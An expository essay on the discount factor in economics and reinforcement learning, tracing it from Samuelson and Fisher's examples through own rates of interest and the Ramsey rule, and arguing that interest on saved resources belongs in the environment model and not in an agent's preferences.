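# The discount factor as interest on saved resources, and why it fails for agents that cannot save

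## The discount factor and the three usual explanations of it

A discount factor is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that multiplies a payoff once for each period of delay. Economists, game theorists and researchers in reinforcement learning (machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error from numerical rewards) use it to compare plans whose payoffs arrive at different times. For example, an agent might have to choose between 10 units now and 11 units next period. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later payoff counts as 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, so the agent takes the 10. With a factor of 0.95, it counts as 10.45, so the agent waits. The two options tie at a factor of 10/11, or about 0.909.

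Reinforcement learning researchers usually write the factor as γ, while economists and game theorists tend to write β or δ. A payoff two periods away has weight γ², a payoff three periods away γ³, and so on. For a stream of payoffs x₀, x₁, x₂, … the discounted sum is

x₀ + γx₁ + γ²x₂ + γ³x₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, three payments of 10 starting now come to 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1.

The discount rate expresses the same quantity as a rate per period, (1 − γ)/γ. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), a review of the economic literature, uses this convention, with the factor equal to 1/(1 + discount rate). A factor of 0.9 corresponds to a rate of 11.1 per cent and a factor of 0.95 to 5.3 per cent. Waiting in the opening example raises the payoff by 10 per cent, which is too little for the first agent and more than enough for the second. *Measuring Time Preferences*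 (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2016) instead defines the rate as −ln γ, which gives 10.5 per cent for a factor of 0.9. The two conventions give similar rates when γ is near 1, but the gap grows as γ falls. At γ = 0.5 they give 100 and 69 per cent.

Lecture slides from ISEG (2013), the economics school of the University of Lisbon, give the present value of a payment of K in every period for ever as K/(1 − γ). One unit per period is therefore worth 10 units now at γ = 0.9, and 20 at γ = 0.95. The number 1/(1 − γ) is called the effective horizon, and it summarises how far ahead such an agent looks. Rewards beyond it still count, since at γ = 0.9 the first ten periods carry only about 65 per cent of the total weight.

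### Decision processes and repeated games

In reinforcement learning, the payoffs are rewards from a decision process. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. It then receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. In the standard version, the Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy assigns an action to every state, and the agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards.

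*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. Each period, a maintenance manager either keeps or replaces a bus engine, which has low or high mileage. Keeping a low-mileage engine yields 1, and half the time it becomes a high-mileage engine. Keeping a high-mileage engine yields 0.2, and its mileage stays high. Replacement costs 0.5 and restores low mileage. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is to replace the engine once its mileage is high. If γ falls to 0.5 and nothing else changes, the best policy is never to replace it, because keeping the high-mileage engine forever is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4, while replacing it is worth only about 0.23.

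In a repeated game, two or more agents play the same stage game again and again, and each can condition its next move on everything that has happened so far. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham's *Discounted Repeated Games*, a set of lecture slides from a game theory course, uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. After three rounds, the history might be mutual cooperation, then one player defecting, then mutual defection. A strategy has to specify a move for round four after this and every other possible history. Each player weights its stage-game payoffs by a discount factor and adds them up, so whether it gives up a gain today to avoid punishment tomorrow depends on how much weight tomorrow has.

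### What the factor multiplies

The "units" in the opening example could be several different things, and the case for discounting them depends on which they are.

A resource is something an agent uses to get what it wants, such as food, materials or money. Money is a resource that trades readily for others. Utility measures how much the agent wants an outcome, and nobody can store or spend it. A person can save, sell or lend a loaf of bread, but not the satisfaction of having eaten it. Reward is the number that a reinforcement learner receives at each step, and the learner is built to accumulate it. "Payoff" is the general word for any of these.

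Reward is easy to confuse with money and with utility. In the bus example, the reward stands for operating profit. A bus company can put profit in the bank, but the learning algorithm just adds 1 to a running score, and it cannot spend that 1 later unless a designer writes a way to do so into the environment. Reward also differs from utility because, as Rawat notes, a reward function is known and specified from outside, whereas economists have to infer a person's utility from their choices.

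Experiments on human patience face the same problem. Researchers cannot hand out utility, so most offer money. Cohen and colleagues found 222 empirical papers on discounting and report that more than 60 per cent asked people to choose between a sum sooner and a sum later. This choice measures a preference about when to have satisfaction only if people consume each payment on the day it arrives. According to Cohen and colleagues, only someone who has no access to other funds or gives no thought to the future would do that.

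### Samuelson's model

The standard formula applies the discount factor to utility. It goes back to a five-page article of 1937, "A Note on Measurement of Utility", by the American economist Paul Samuelson. In the discrete form that textbooks now use, a person at time t ranks plans of consumption c by

u(cₜ) + γu(cₜ₊₁) + γ²u(cₜ₊₂) + … , with γ = 1/(1 + ρ),

where u is the utility of one period's consumption and ρ is the person's own discount rate. Two assumptions do most of the work. Utility in a period depends on that period's consumption alone, and one constant rate covers every delay and every kind of good.

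Samuelson was after something else when he wrote this down. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that his aim was to measure utility on a scale where differences in utility have meaning, and that discounting came in as a step on the way. He imagined a person who receives a sum S at the start of a period and spreads the spending over it, with prices and tastes fixed. Spending at a rate x gives utility U(x), and the person maximises

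J = ∫ U(x) e^(−πt) dt,

where π is the discount rate on utility. Unspent money earns interest at a rate r, so the spending plan has to satisfy

S = ∫ x e^(−rt) dt.

The best plan meets the condition U′(x) = λe^((π − r)t), where U′(x) is the extra utility from a little more spending and λ is a constant. If π and r are equal, that extra utility is the same at every date and the person spends evenly. If π is larger, and each additional unit of spending adds less utility than the one before, spending falls over time. An observer who knows both rates can infer U from the spending pattern. The model has two separate rates, π for satisfaction and r for money in the bank.

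Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that anyone maximises the sum in his formula, and he disavowed any link between the formula and welfare. Frederick and colleagues show how much it left out. John Rae, who opened the subject in 1834, had explained saving by the wish to leave something to others, self-restraint, the uncertainty of life and the pull of immediate pleasures. Samuelson's model combines all such motives into one number. Economists still adopted it almost at once, and its standing rose in 1960 when Tjalling Koopmans derived it from a set of axioms. Frederick and colleagues attribute its eventual dominance largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to the compound interest formula, since no body of evidence supported it. That resemblance is also one reason γ is hard to explain.

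### The three explanations

Computer scientists adopted Samuelson's formula, replacing utility with reward, and needed a justification for the discount factor. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey of the field by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, gives three. The factor can be treated as an interest rate, as the probability of living another step, or as "a mathematical trick to bound the infinite sum".

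On the interest-rate reading, γ = 1/(1 + r), where r is the return per period on resources received now and invested, so interest of 5 per cent gives a factor of 0.952. γ is not itself the interest rate, since a γ of 0.95 would then mean interest of 95 per cent a period. On the survival reading, γ is the chance that the agent, or the interaction, lasts one more period. On the convenience reading, γ is a mathematical device and describes nothing about the world or the agent. An endless stream of rewards can add up to infinity, and a factor below 1 keeps the total finite if the rewards are bounded. Kaelbling and colleagues give mathematical convenience as a dominant reason for the attention the discounted model has received, because it is easier to handle than a fixed horizon.

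Fifteen years later, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give the same three explanations in *Time Consistent Discounting*, a more theoretical paper that studies a very wide class of discounting schemes. They justify geometric discounting, which uses weights of the form γᵗ, by a chance 1 − γ of dying at each step, by its analytic simplicity, and by its fit with fixed interest rates. The mortality argument assumes that the agent does not care what happens after its death. The simplicity includes time consistency as well as finite sums, which means that the agent's later choices follow its earlier plan unless it learns something new.

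Game theory teachers give much the same explanations. In *Infinitely Repeated Games*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham say the discount factor can mean either that the player cares more about the near term or that the player cares equally about all periods but the game may end after any of them. Crosetto, in *repeated games*, lists impatience, death, interest and the falling value of extra income to someone who is getting richer, and uses a single δ for all of them. Slides from the University of Michigan go furthest, with the equation δ = 1 − p = 1/(1 + r), where p is the chance that the game ends and r is the interest rate.

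A 5 per cent chance of the game ending (p) and an interest rate of about 5.3 per cent (r) both give a discount factor of 0.95, so two players who discount for these different reasons rank every stream of payoffs in the same way. If the bank closes, the player who discounts because of interest no longer has a reason to, but the player who expects the game to end still does. Both reasons can also apply to the same payment, and the combined factor is then the product of the two factors, (1 − p)/(1 + r), which here is about 0.90.

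### A fact about preferences or a setting

The explanation people give for the discount factor depends partly on their field. Rawat divides the study of sequential decisions into a culture of inference, to which most economists belong, and a culture of control, to which most engineers belong. Researchers in the inference culture try to estimate the discount factor, which they regard as a person's actual willingness to trade present for future consumption. In the control culture, it is often a tuning parameter that the user chooses, partly because a factor below 1 helps the standard algorithms converge. Rawat adds that the division is not absolute, since Pitis (2019) has given an axiomatic account of the engineers' factor.

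Two cases show how much the practices differ. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) cites work by the economists Krusell and Smith, who wanted a model economy to reproduce the extreme concentration of wealth in real data. They gave its inhabitants different discount factors, and those with higher factors accumulated more assets. The discount factor in their model is part of a claim about what people are like. In *What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography* (2023), a study of agents that trace nerve fibres through brain scans, the researchers chose γ for performance, not to describe how patient the agents are. They tried several values and kept whichever worked best, which for most agents was between 0.5 and 0.85, well below the usual 0.9 to 0.99. They suggest that a low value may discourage agents from looping around inside the brain's white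 matter to collect more reward, because an agent that gives little weight to later steps gains less from looping.

The choice of γ still affects which behaviour counts as best. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that chooses once among three paths. The paths' discounted totals correspond to a reward of 2 on every step from the third onward, 10 from the sixth, or 11 from the seventh, with rewards discounted from the first step. At γ = 0.9 the paths are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is best. The first is best at γ = 0.2, and the third at γ = 0.95. The last two paths again offer a choice between 10 and, one period later, 11, so the tipping point between them is again 0.909. A programmer who raises γ from 0.9 to 0.95 to make training work better therefore also changes the best path from the second to the third.

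Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence, including doubt about whether it will happen, and "time preference" for the narrower case of preferring immediate utility to delayed utility. Pure time preference, caring less about a satisfaction only because it comes later, is a fact about what an agent wants. It appears on the game theorists' lists as impatience, but it is missing from the 1996 list. The three explanations on that list are based on a return on investment, a probability and a property of infinite sums. Lattimore and Hutter report an argument that an explicit discount factor is unnecessary, because a description of the environment can include the risks of delay and the advantages of early consumption. Which of the three explanations, if any, makes γ a description of what the agent wants?

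## How interest on saved resources produces a discount factor

Suppose a bank pays and charges interest at 5 per cent a year. Someone who receives 100 today can deposit it and withdraw 105 in a year. Someone who will receive 105 in a year can borrow 100 today and repay the loan with the later payment. Either person can end up with what the other has, so the two payments are equally good. A payment a year from now is therefore worth 100/105, or about 0.952, times as much as the same payment today.

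Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, give the general version. Their paper is about how an artificial general intelligence might weigh the future, but the derivation works for anyone with a bank account. They take an agent that can borrow and lend at a fixed rate, here r, and ask what payment Y, arriving after t periods, would make it indifferent to receiving X now. The answer is

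X(1 + r)ᵗ = Y, or equally X = [1/(1 + r)]ᵗ × Y.

With γ = 1/(1 + r), this becomes X = γᵗY, the standard discounting formula. Miller and Yampolskiy specify that the agent discounts this way "with respect to money".

The same reasoning gives the present value of a stream of payments, which is the amount the market would exchange for it now. Deardorff (2000), in the course handout *Discounting*, writes this as the sum of the payments Xₜ, each divided by (1 + r)ᵗ. Rasmusen (2009), in *Notes on Discounting and Dynamic Programming*, gives the example of 1,000 dollars paid at the end of every year for ever. At 5 per cent interest, the present value is 20,000 dollars, because 20,000 dollars in the bank earns 1,000 dollars a year.

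The derivation relies on several facts about the agent's circumstances:

- The payoff is a resource, such as money or grain, and not utility.
- The agent can carry the resource forward. Otherwise the 100 that arrives today never becomes 105.
- The return is positive. If r is zero the factor is 1, and if r is negative the factor is above 1.
- The return is certain. An investment that turns 100 into either 90 or 120, with equal chances, returns 5 per cent on average, but a cautious agent would rather have a guaranteed 105.
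- The agent can borrow as well as lend, in any amount and at the same rate.

Nothing on this list concerns how the agent feels about waiting. The agent only has to prefer more of the resource to less.

The argument requires that the agent can both lend and borrow. Lending at 5 per cent makes 100 now at least as good as 105 in a year, and borrowing at the same rate makes 105 in a year at least as good as 100 now. If the agent can save at 5 per cent but cannot borrow, only the first comparison is guaranteed. A payment next year then counts for at most 0.952 of the same payment today, and may count for much less if the agent has no savings and bills to pay. Deardorff notes that without markets for borrowing and lending, the present equivalent of a stream would be subjective and would depend on the decision-maker's options at various times.

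Deardorff also requires the interest rate to stay constant. If the rate is 5 per cent this year and 10 per cent next year, a payment one year away has weight 1/1.05, or 0.952, and a payment two years away has weight 1/(1.05 × 1.10), or 0.866. The agent can still calculate a present value, but no single γ satisfies both γ = 0.952 and γ² = 0.866.

### Storage, production and trade

An agent can carry a resource forward by storing it, by using it to produce more, or by trading it for a claim on later resources. A farmer with a sack of grain can leave it in the barn, sow it, or lend it to a neighbour.

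If grain keeps perfectly, a farmer who receives a sack of it today can store it until next year or eat it sooner. Receiving it today is therefore at least as good as receiving it next year, but the ability to store it does not determine how much better. If he plans to eat the grain next year anyway, the two dates are equally good. If he is hungry now, he prefers to receive it today, but how strongly depends on his hunger and on what else he has to eat.

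If one unit now can become s units next period, then one unit now is worth at least s units later, and the discount factor is at most 1/s. Storage without loss or growth has s = 1, so it caps the factor at 1 but gives no reason for a lower one. A herd that grows by 10 per cent a year lowers the cap to 1/1.1, or about 0.909. The factor is determined exactly only if the agent can also turn later units into earlier ones, either by borrowing or by drawing on a stock it was going to carry forward. For example, a farmer with a full barn who learns that another sack will arrive next year can eat an extra sack today.

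In *The Theory of Interest* (1930), the economist Irving Fisher separates trade, such as borrowing and lending, from changes in how people use their capital. A loan at the market rate leaves present value unchanged because the repayments have the same present value as the sum lent. Switching land from grazing to timber usually changes its present value. Fisher adds that borrowing and lending cannot alter the income of society as a whole, because there is nobody outside it to trade with. When one farmer lends grain to another, the lender has less to eat this year and the borrower has more. For society as a whole to have more grain next year, someone has to store it or grow it.

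### Fisher's sailors

To show what storage and production do on their own, Fisher imagines sailors shipwrecked on a barren island whose only food is hard-tack, a dry ship's biscuit that doesn't spoil. One of them has 100,000 pounds of it. He can eat it all in the first year or spread it over many, but the total will always be 100,000 pounds. If he gives up one pound this year, he has exactly one more pound to eat in a later year. The rate of interest in hard-tack is therefore zero, and the discount factor is 1.

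The sailors need not be equally patient for this to hold. Fisher describes a spendthrift who wants generous rations, even though starvation will come sooner, and a miser who eats sparingly. Both treat a pound of hard-tack today as the exact equivalent of a pound due in a year, because each still has a store and can move a pound from one year to the other. They differ only in how fast they eat. Fisher says that both, even the spendthrift, have a zero rate of "impatience", because he is measuring how a person would trade one more pound now against one more pound later once the eating plan is settled. He also points out that all the sailors save something, although saving earns them nothing.

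Next, Fisher gives the sailors figs, which lose 50 per cent a year to spoilage. A sailor who puts 100 figs aside has 50 next year, so the rate of interest in figs is minus 50 per cent. The formula γ = 1/(1 + r) then gives 1/0.5 = 2. One fig next year is worth two figs today, since a sailor has to set aside two now to have one then. The discount factor is above 1 because figs received next year avoid a year of spoilage, not because the sailors care more about next year than about this one.

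Fisher illustrates a positive interest rate with a flock of sheep. The owner can have 100 units of mutton and wool today or 110 next year, with a further 10 per cent for each year after that, so the interest rate is 10 per cent and the discount factor is 10/11. In another version, which Fisher credits to the economist Harry G. Brown, fruit trees take 100 units of fruit to plant, yield 110 units a year later and then die.

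Fisher concludes from these cases that nothing in human nature or in the nature of things forces a rate of interest to be positive. Zero and negative rates are rare because crops and animals grow, and because canning and cold storage preserve much of what would otherwise rot. Durable goods also keep the rate from falling below zero, since a person who can store 100 bushels of wheat without loss or cost will not lend them in return for 95. Fisher notes that this limit does not apply to perishable goods, and that someone who lends strawberries in summer might accept fewer back in winter.

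### Own rates of interest

Hard-tack, figs and sheep each have their own rate because each sailor or shepherd deals in a single good. In an economy with many goods, a good's own rate of interest is the percentage more or less of it that a given amount today exchanges for later. Keynes (1936), in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, defines it using wheat. If 100 quarters of wheat today (a quarter is an old measure of grain) exchange for 105 quarters delivered in a year, the wheat-rate of interest is 5 per cent. If they exchange for 95, it is minus 5 per cent.

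This rate can exist even if nobody lends wheat. The Italian economist Piero Sraffa explained why in a 1932 review of a book by Friedrich Hayek. *An issue with own-rates* (Grieve, 2013) quotes Sraffa's example of a cotton spinner who borrows money for three months, buys raw cotton with it, and at the same time sells the cotton for delivery three months later. The spinner has cotton now and owes cotton later, so in effect he has borrowed cotton.

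Keynes shows how to work out the rate. Suppose that 100 quarters of wheat cost £100 for immediate delivery (the spot price) and £107 for delivery in a year (the forward price), while money earns 5 per cent. The owner of 100 quarters can sell them today, lend the £100 and have £105 in a year. At the forward price this buys 98.1 quarters, so the wheat-rate is about minus 2 per cent. In general,

1 + wheat-rate = (1 + money-rate) × spot price / forward price.

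Sraffa's rule gives the same result. It starts with the interest on the price of 100 quarters, here £5, and adds the spot price minus the forward price, here minus £7. The total is minus £2, which is minus 1.9 quarters at the forward price. *How to Think about Own Rates of Interest, Version 2.0* (2014), a post on the economics blog Uneasy Money, corrects the blog's earlier mistake of treating the ratio of spot to forward price as the own rate. That ratio alone would give minus 6.5 per cent in Keynes's example, because it omits the interest on money.

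The same person on the same day therefore has a discount factor of 0.952 for money and 107/105, or 1.019, for wheat. The two are consistent because a claim to 100 quarters next year is a claim to £107 next year, which is worth £101.90 today, and £101.90 buys 101.9 quarters today. A person's discount factor therefore has to be stated for a particular good. Fisher had seen this well before Sraffa. Uneasy Money quotes a passage from his earlier book *The Rate of Interest*, in which he says there are as many rates of interest in goods as there are goods that diverge in value.

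Keynes then split the own rate into parts, each measured in the asset itself. An asset has a yield q, a carrying cost c for storage and wastage, and a liquidity premium l, which is what people would pay for the convenience or security of having it at their disposal. Its own rate is q − c + l. Fisher's sheep have a yield of 10 per cent, his figs have a carrying cost of 50 per cent, and his hard-tack has neither. Money in a drawer yields nothing and costs almost nothing to keep, but Keynes gives it a substantial liquidity premium. That premium doesn't increase the stock, since one banknote is still one banknote a year later. An agent working out how much of a resource it will have next year should therefore count only q − c.

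Grieve argues that this formula changed the meaning of the term. In Sraffa's usage an own rate is the cost of borrowing a good, but for most of his chapter Keynes uses it for the return on holding one. In the wheat example, a trader who borrows £100, buys 100 quarters and sells them forward has to give up only 98.1 quarters' worth to repay the £105. The rate is minus 2 per cent on Sraffa's convention and plus 2 per cent on Keynes's later one. In unpublished notes, Sraffa objected that if nobody expects prices to change, all commodities have the same rate, "whether it be a delight or a nuisance to possess them". A discount factor should use Sraffa's convention, because that convention compares an amount of a good now with an amount of the same good later.

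### Why patient and impatient owners choose the same project

Suppose an agent can choose only one of two projects. Project A pays 100 now, and project B pays 115 in a year. The agent can lend and borrow at 10 per cent. B is then worth 115/1.1 = 104.5 today, which is more than A.

An impatient agent that wants to spend everything now should still choose B, because it can borrow 104.5 against the later payment, while A gives it only 100. A patient agent that wants to spend everything next year gets 115 from B, but only 110 from lending the 100 it gets from A. An agent that wants to spend 50 now can lend the other 50 under A and have 55 next year. Under B, it can borrow 50, repay 55 next year and have 60 left. B leaves it with 5 more next year, whatever amount it wants to spend now.

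Fisher's own example is a landowner who can use a plot for farming, forestry or mining. Farming yields 450 dollars a year for ever. Forestry yields nothing for two years, then 300, then 400, and 500 a year from the fifth year on. Mining yields 2,000 in the first year and 200 less each year until the mine is exhausted. Fisher gives these present values, in dollars:

| Use of the land | At 5% | At 4½% | At 4% |
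|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 9,000 | 10,000 | 11,250 |
| Forestry | 8,820 | 9,920 | 11,300 |
| Mining | 9,110 | 9,280 | 9,450 |

At 5 per cent interest, the owner should mine even if he would like a steady income. He spends 455.50 of the first year's 2,000 dollars and lends the other 1,544.50. He keeps lending the surplus until the ninth year, when the mine yields only 400 and he starts to draw on the loans. Once the mine is empty, he has a fund of 9,110 dollars that pays 455.50 a year for ever. This income is as steady as farming's and 5.50 a year higher. If he prefers income that starts late and rises, he can lend more in the early years and reproduce the forestry pattern, ending with 516 dollars a year instead of the 500 that forestry pays.

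The owner therefore picks the use with the highest present value, then borrows or lends so that the income arrives when he wants it. His preferences about timing affect only the borrowing and lending. Economists call this the Fisher separation theorem. HET Website's *Irving Fisher's Theory of Investment* follows a later restatement by the economist Jack Hirshleifer, in which a firm's choice of investments depends on neither its owner's preferences nor how the firm raises the money.

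Separation holds even for an agent whose preferences change as a date approaches. Miller and Yampolskiy describe an agent that gives a payment t days away a weight of 1/(1 + t). On Monday it prefers 30 on Wednesday to 16 on Tuesday, since 30/3 is more than 16/2. On Tuesday it takes the 16, since 30/2 is only 15. If the weights instead apply to spending and the agent can borrow at 1 per cent a day, then on Tuesday it can choose the 30, borrow 29.70 against it and spend nearly twice as much that day as the 16 would allow. It therefore chooses the 30 on both days, although it may still change its mind about when to spend the money.

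### When borrowing costs more than lending earns

Fisher called his assumption of free borrowing and lending at one rate "a violent one". If a landowner's whole wealth consisted of young forests and he could not borrow against them, he would have to starve or give up some of his holdings. He might sensibly choose a use of his land that paid sooner, even if its present value was lower. Fisher thought that a businessman with access to loan markets could largely ignore the problem, but that everyone faces it to some degree.

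If lending earns 5 per cent and borrowing costs 20 per cent, the owner of project B can raise only 115/1.2 = 95.8 today by borrowing against the 115 the project pays next year.

| | A, one rate of 10% | B, one rate of 10% | A, lend at 5%, borrow at 20% | B, lend at 5%, borrow at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most the agent can spend now | 100 | 104.5 | 100 | 95.8 |
| Most the agent can spend in a year | 110 | 115 | 105 | 115 |

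An agent that spends 66.7 now has 35 left for next year under either project. A is better if the agent wants to spend more than that now, and B is better if it wants to spend less. The market no longer determines which project is better, so the agent has to choose based on when it prefers to spend.

The choice also depends on the agent's other resources. An agent with 200 in savings should choose B even if it wants to spend 100 at once, because it can withdraw money that was earning 5 per cent instead of borrowing at 20 per cent. B is therefore worth 115/1.05 = 109.5 to it today. Two equally impatient people can choose different projects if only one of them has savings.

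Hirshleifer concluded in 1958 that the present-value rule fails when borrowing and lending rates differ. Puu and Ruiz (2008), in *Investment decisions reconsidered*, show that it sometimes still holds. They calculate the value of each project under every possible sequence of borrowing and lending rates. A project with two payment dates has two such values, and the number doubles with each further date. If the same project has the highest value under every sequence, everyone should choose it, whatever their other income and however patient they are. Otherwise, the choice depends on the person.

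Choosing B over A means giving up 100 now for 115 in a year, a return of 15 per cent. In *The Theory of Interest*, Fisher calls this the "rate of return over cost", the interest rate at which two options have the same present value. If borrowing costs 12 per cent, borrowing against B raises 102.7 today, so everyone should choose B. If lending pays 16 per cent, 100 now grows to 116 in a year, so everyone should choose A. People can reasonably disagree only when 15 per cent lies between the lending and borrowing rates. Puu and Ruiz find the same pattern for an investment that returns 50 per cent. Everyone should accept it when saving earns nothing and loans cost 25 per cent, and nobody should when saving earns 75 per cent and loans cost 100 per cent. When the rates are 40 and 60 per cent, the choice depends on the investor.

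The factor 1/(1 + r) is therefore the price today of one unit of money next year. If an agent can lend and borrow at 10 per cent, it can buy or sell that unit for 0.909. If lending earns 5 per cent and borrowing costs 20 per cent, it pays 0.952 to buy the unit but gets only 0.833 for selling it.

Like other prices, the interest rate depends on supply and demand. In Fisher's account, the landowner mines at 5 per cent and has early income to lend, but at 4 per cent he plants trees and may need to borrow. The rate settles where the amount people want to lend equals the amount others want to borrow, so it reflects everyone's impatience as well as what land and animals can yield. A small borrower or lender has to take the rate as given. If it falls from 5 to 4 per cent, that agent's discount factor for money rises from 0.952 to 0.962, even though what the agent wants has not changed.

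## Why an interest rate is not a preference about time

An interest rate describes what an agent can do with a resource, so it belongs in the environment model, the description of what follows from each action. If a designer also puts the interest rate into the agent's preferences, the agent can end up much worse off.

Suppose an agent holds one unit of a resource that grows by 10 per cent a period. It can spend the whole amount in any period from 0 to 10, after which the resource is worthless. The agent's utility is linear, so two units give it twice as much utility as one, and it gives utility the same weight in every period. It therefore waits until period 10 and spends 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59 units.

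Suppose the designer sets γ to 1/1.1 because the resource earns 10 per cent. Spending in period t then scores γᵗ × 1.1ᵗ = 1 for every t, so the agent is indifferent between all eleven dates. If the designer rounds γ down from 0.909 to 0.9, each period of waiting multiplies the score by 0.99, and the agent spends at once and gets 1 unit instead of 2.59.

| Discount factor | Score at period 0 | Score at period 5 | Score at period 10 | Units the agent spends |
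|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.61 | 2.59 | 2.59 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 2.59 |
| 1/1.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | anything from 1 to 2.59 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1 |

The designer counts the return twice, once as growth in the resource and once as a reason to discount whatever the agent gets by waiting.

Present-value calculations avoid this mistake because they leave the growth out of the list of payments. Suppose resources grow by 10% per period, and the agent can receive either 1 unit now or 1.05 units next period. Discounting at 1/1.1 gives 1 against 0.955. Letting both amounts grow until period 10, without discounting, gives 2.59 against 2.48. Both methods favour the earlier unit by the same proportion. The factor 1/1.1 accounts for an investment that the description omits. If the description includes the investment and the designer also discounts, the agent still ranks the two receipts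 correctly, but it no longer has a reason to hold the resource until period 10, because the discounting cancels the growth.

### The saver's condition

With linear utility, the agent saves everything for one date. People usually get less from each further unit they spend in a year, so they spread their spending out. Let c₀ and c₁ be a person's spending this year and next, and let u be the utility of one year's spending. Here β is the discount factor on utility, and the market's factor is 1/(1 + r). A person who can save and borrow at the rate r does best with a plan that satisfies

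u′(c₀) = β(1 + r)u′(c₁).

The left side is the utility she loses by spending one unit less this year. If she deposits that unit, she has 1 + r more units next year. Each adds u′(c₁) of utility, which she weights by β. She should save more if the right side is larger and less if it is smaller. Economists call this equality the Euler equation.

For example, if u is the natural logarithm of spending, then u′(c) = 1/c and the condition becomes c₁ = β(1 + r)c₀. A person with 100 to spend over two years chooses as follows.

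| | Equal weight on both years (β = 1) | Less weight on next year (β = 1/1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| No interest | 50, then 50 | 52.4, then 47.6 |
| 10 per cent interest | 50, then 55 | 52.4, then 52.4 |

The person who cares equally about both years spends equally in both if there is no interest, and spends more in the second year if there is. Interest therefore gives her a reason to postpone spending but no reason to care less about next year's satisfaction, and only the lower β moves spending towards the present.

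Interest gives her a reason to save, because each unit she spends now means giving up more next year. But it also makes her richer, which is a reason to spend more in both years. With logarithmic utility, these two effects cancel, so her first-year spending stays at 50. If the utility of extra spending falls faster, with u′(c) = 1/c², she spends 51.2 in the first year and 53.7 in the second, so her spending still rises, but by less.

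The saver's condition also explains how a patient person can discount money at 1/1.1. At 10 per cent interest, she spends 50 this year and 55 next year, so an extra unit adds 1/50 to her utility this year and 1/55 next year. The second gain is 1/1.1 times the first, so she would accept 0.909 of a unit now in place of one unit next year, although she gives next year's utility full weight. The person with β = 1/1.1 would accept the same trade. She spends the same amount in both years, so an extra unit adds the same utility in each, but she gives next year's utility less weight. An observer who sees only that trade cannot tell which of them is patient.

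### The Ramsey rule

The Ramsey rule, named after the British mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey, separates these two reasons for accepting less now:

r = ρ + ηg.

If β = 1/(1 + ρ), spending grows at a rate g, so that c₁ = (1 + g)c₀, and u′(c) = c^(−η), then the saver's condition becomes 1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^η. When the rates are small, this is close to the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + ηg.

The first term, ρ, is the discount rate on utility. If risk plays no part, it measures pure time preference. The second term, ηg, multiplies the growth rate of spending, g, by η, which measures how fast the value of an extra unit falls as spending rises. When spending rises by 1 per cent, the value of an extra unit falls by about 1 per cent if η = 1, the logarithmic case, and by about 2 per cent if η = 2. So ηg is the rate at which extra units lose value because the person is getting richer.

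If ρ is 1 per cent, g is 2 per cent and η is 2, the interest rate is 5 per cent. It is also 5 per cent if ρ is zero, g is 2 per cent and η is 2.5, or if ρ is 5 per cent and spending does not grow at all. Someone who knows only the interest rate cannot work out ρ. The rule also allows negative rates. If ρ is zero, η is 2 and spending shrinks by 1 per cent a year, the rate is minus 2 per cent, because an extra loaf is worth more later, when people have less.

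A small saver takes the interest rate r as given, and her spending grows at the rate (r − ρ)/η under the rule. In a society that cannot trade with outsiders and whose harvests grow at a fixed rate, the harvests determine the growth rate of spending, g, and the interest rate has to adjust to it.

The rule fails for people who cannot borrow. Suppose a student with logarithmic utility and β = 1 has 50 to spend this year and 100 next year. An extra unit adds 1/50 to her utility this year and 1/100 next year, so she would need two units next year to give up one now, a return of 100 per cent, even though she values utility in both years equally.

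Economists who estimate ρ from household spending run into the same problem. Cohen and colleagues discuss a 1991 study by Lawrance, who used the saver's condition to estimate discount rates for American families. She found about 12 per cent a year for white, college-educated families in the top fifth of incomes and 19 per cent for non-white families without a college education in the bottom fifth. She did not control for differences in income growth between the groups. If families spend their income as it arrives because they cannot borrow, the growth of their spending may have little to do with patience. Gourinchas and Parker (2002) allowed for limits on borrowing, uncertain income and changes in the family over time, and estimated 5 per cent.

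### Leaving time to the environment

A designer can leave out the discount factor. Lattimore and Hutter include "no discounting" in their list of discounting schemes, which gives every reward a weight of 1 regardless of its date. They credit Legg and Hutter (2007) and Legg (2008) with the argument that the environment can supply the reasons to act early or late.

In the example of the growing resource, the environment model includes the amount the agent holds. Waiting multiplies that amount by 1.1, and spending turns it into reward. If the resource spoils, waiting might multiply the amount by 0.95 instead. If the resource can be stolen, waiting might sometimes leave the agent with nothing. An agent that weights reward equally at all dates responds sensibly in each case.

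This agent also responds sensibly when the growth rate changes. If growth falls from 10 to 5 per cent, it still waits until period 10 and gets 1.63 units. An agent that still uses the old rate's discount factor, 1/1.1, spends at once and gets 1 unit, because each period of waiting multiplies its score by 1.05/1.1, or about 0.955.

Without discounting, the total reward has to stay finite for some other reason. Lattimore and Hutter require that, under every policy, the expected value of future rewards shrinks towards zero as time passes. The example meets this condition because the agent can receive no reward after period 10. Without that deadline, there would be no best date to spend, because waiting one more period would always add 10 per cent.

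Lattimore and Hutter call the approach elegant and say it allows much more complex preferences about timing than a list of weights does. They add that explicit weights let whoever controls the agent directly adjust how short-sighted it is.

The argument does not rule out impatience. A designer could make the same meal yield less reward with each period that passes, which would build a preference for early meals into the environment model. Growth in a stock of grain is not a preference, because the grain grows at the same rate whoever owns it.

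### Choices between dated payments

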